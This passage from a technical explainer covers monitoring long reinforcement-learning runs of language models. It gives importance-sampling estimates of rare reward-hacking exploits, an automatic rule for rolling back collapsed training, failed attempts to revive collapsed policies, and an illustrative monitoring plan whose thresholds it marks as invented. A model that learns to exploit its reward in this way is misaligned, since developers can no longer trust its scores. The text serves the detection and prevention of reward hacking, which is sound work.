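where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write opening $y_i$ itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the copy would. For example, suppose 10 of 100 attempts end in exploits, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of those openings. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

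Early in training, these estimates were several hundred to 100,000 times too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 0.0000003% and the measured rate was 0.029%. Most early exploits seem to have been accidental. Of the 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% came with no reasoning about exploits, so openings that discussed exploits did not capture the most common way exploits arose.

The trend in the estimates was more useful for predicting which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. EleutherAI scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a type that emerges ranks above one that doesn't. The AUC was 0.90 with two early checkpoints and 1.00 with three.

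The test had only 16 cases, though, and was easier than monitoring a real run because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other material. The training was also supervised, so the method still needs a test on exploits that a policy discovers by itself during reinforcement learning.

For known exploits, counting them may be enough. The model's exploit rate reached 0.3% at the second checkpoint. At that rate, a step with 1,000 rollouts would contain about three exploits, which a specific check could find. Importance sampling would be most useful for much rarer exploits.

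Both detectors need checkpoints or rollouts from the run itself, unlike SimHack and the model collapse step, which developers can use before a full-size run.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause. If the test environment has failed, developers should repair it and repeat the evaluation before they change the training. If the policy has found an exploit, they should fix the reward first. A lower learning rate would probably only delay the exploit, and more exploration could help the policy find others.

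When training becomes unstable, developers can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate or encourage exploration. Rolling back with the same settings isn't always enough, as the repeated restarts of Llama 4 Scout showed. Developers can also start lowering the learning rate before anything goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, time the decay by the surge in answer length.

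*Long-MDR* turns its definition of collapse into an automatic rule that triggers all three measures. The software tracks moving averages of entropy and of the answer score. If $\Delta H$ and $\Delta a$ are their changes over a fixed number of updates, two conditions must hold:

$$\Delta H\le-\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\Delta a|\le\delta_a$$

Here $\delta_H$ is the smallest fall in entropy that counts as sharp, and $\delta_a$ is the largest change in score that counts as flat. Suppose $\delta_H$ is 0.10 and $\delta_a$ is 0.02. A fall in entropy from 0.40 to 0.25 meets the rule if the score moves from 0.52 to 0.53, but not if the score rises to 0.60.

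When both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the software restores the policy and optimiser from a checkpoint before the collapse. It also raises the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cuts the learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$.

One reported rescue involved a Qwen3.5-9B research agent trained with 512 rollouts per step. Training resumed from step 20 and ran to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, KL grew more slowly, and the validation score rose above that of the original run. The final score was 42.3% with a limit of 75 tool-use turns, but the model scored only 35.7% with a limit of 50, so part of the gain may come from the higher limit. The rescue also changed two settings at once, so it's unclear which one helped.

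The rule may also miss a fast collapse, because a score that has already fallen sharply is no longer flat. It would have missed the LEGO-RL collapse too, because entropy rose. A separate alarm for falling scores would cover both cases.

### Failed attempts to revive a collapsed policy

Long-MDR's rescue started from a policy that still worked. The July 2026 study tried to revive policies after they had collapsed, and three attempts failed:

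- **More training.** Success did not return in another 120 steps with the 1.7B model.
- **Removing the cause gradually.** The researcher slowly reduced the prediction reward in a 4B run. It was almost zero for the last 30 steps or so, but the policy did not recover.
- **Changing the algorithm.** Another 4B run resumed 70 steps after its first score of zero, without the division by the standard deviation. All eleven checks over the next 50 steps were still at 0%.

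The third result is the most informative because the same change prevented collapse when the researcher made it from the start. By this point, every attempt in every group failed, so the task reward gave the policy nothing to reinforce. Entropy had also rebounded, so overly predictable choices alone don't explain why the policy was stuck.

The outcome depended on when the researcher removed the prediction reward. When it was removed early, while success was rising, the policy did not collapse and averaged 40.1% at the end.

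A score of zero isn't always permanent. One of the 8B runs that imitated correct predictions scored zero at three checks between steps 20 and 30, then recovered without intervention and reached 85.0% on the final test. Another run with the same settings but a different random seed stayed at zero for 130 steps. The study didn't test supervised training on successful episodes, which might supply the missing examples.

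### An illustrative plan for extending a run from 200 steps to 600

Suppose a developer has trained a 4B model on math problems for 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. A program checks the final answers. The developer wants to continue to step 600 with three random seeds. The thresholds and results in this example are invented, and a real project should set its own thresholds from its first 200 steps.

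| What to log | How often | When to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and entropy | Every step | Ten-step average of entropy falls below half its value at step 200 |
| All-correct and all-wrong groups | Every step | The all-wrong share rises for 20 steps |
| Answer length and share cut off | Every step | More than 5% of answers hit the limit |
| KL, gradient norm and sampler-trainer agreement | Every step | A lasting jump, or agreement below 0.98 |
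| Accuracy on 500 held-out problems | Every 20 steps | 5 points below the average of three earlier checks |
| Fifty rewarded answers, read by a person | Every 20 steps | Any exploit |

The developer also saves the model and the optimiser every 20 steps and keeps all the checkpoints, because the most recent one may already be too damaged to use.

Testing 500 problems every 20 steps adds about 5% to the number of answers the model generates. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is at most 2.2 points. Comparing a new check with the average of three earlier ones reduces the noise, so a difference of 5 points is about two standard errors.

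Comparing each score with the best so far would cause false alarms, because the highest of the 20 scores from steps 220 to 600 could be about 4 points too high by luck alone. Comparing with a moving average could miss a slow decline, so the developer also compares each score with the average around step 200.

If an exploit appears in 5% of rewarded answers, reading 50 of them gives a 92% chance of seeing it, but if it appears in 1%, the chance is only 39%. An automatic check for known exploits should therefore run on every rollout.

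Suppose entropy in the second seed's run falls from 0.30 at step 300 to 0.14 at step 340, while training reward stays flat. Accuracy over the last three checks averages 62%. The developer reads some answers, finds less variety but no exploits, and starts testing every ten steps. Accuracy is 56% at step 360 and 54% at step 370. Two results in a row are more than 5 points below the 62% average, so the developer pauses the run.

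Before rolling back, the developer confirms that all 500 test problems ran correctly and that the sampling and training programs still agree. The run then returns to step 300, before entropy began to fall, and continues in three branches:

- one with the original settings;
- one with half the learning rate;
- one with half the learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

The first branch matters because new random samples might avoid the collapse without any change in settings. If the budget allows only one branch, the developer can change both settings together, as *Long-MDR* did, but won't learn which change helped. If accuracy collapses again in every branch, the developer stops and keeps the model from step 300.

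Comparisons across seeds should measure each run's gain from its own score at step 200. In the July 2026 study, the final scores of healthy 4B runs differed by 4 to 17 points between seeds, which could hide a real gain from longer training. If the first seed rises from 57% to 61% and the third from 63% to 65%, the gains are 4 and 2 points. The second seed's run still counts as collapsed even if one of its branches recovers. The compute used for the extension includes the 70 discarded steps and every extra branch.
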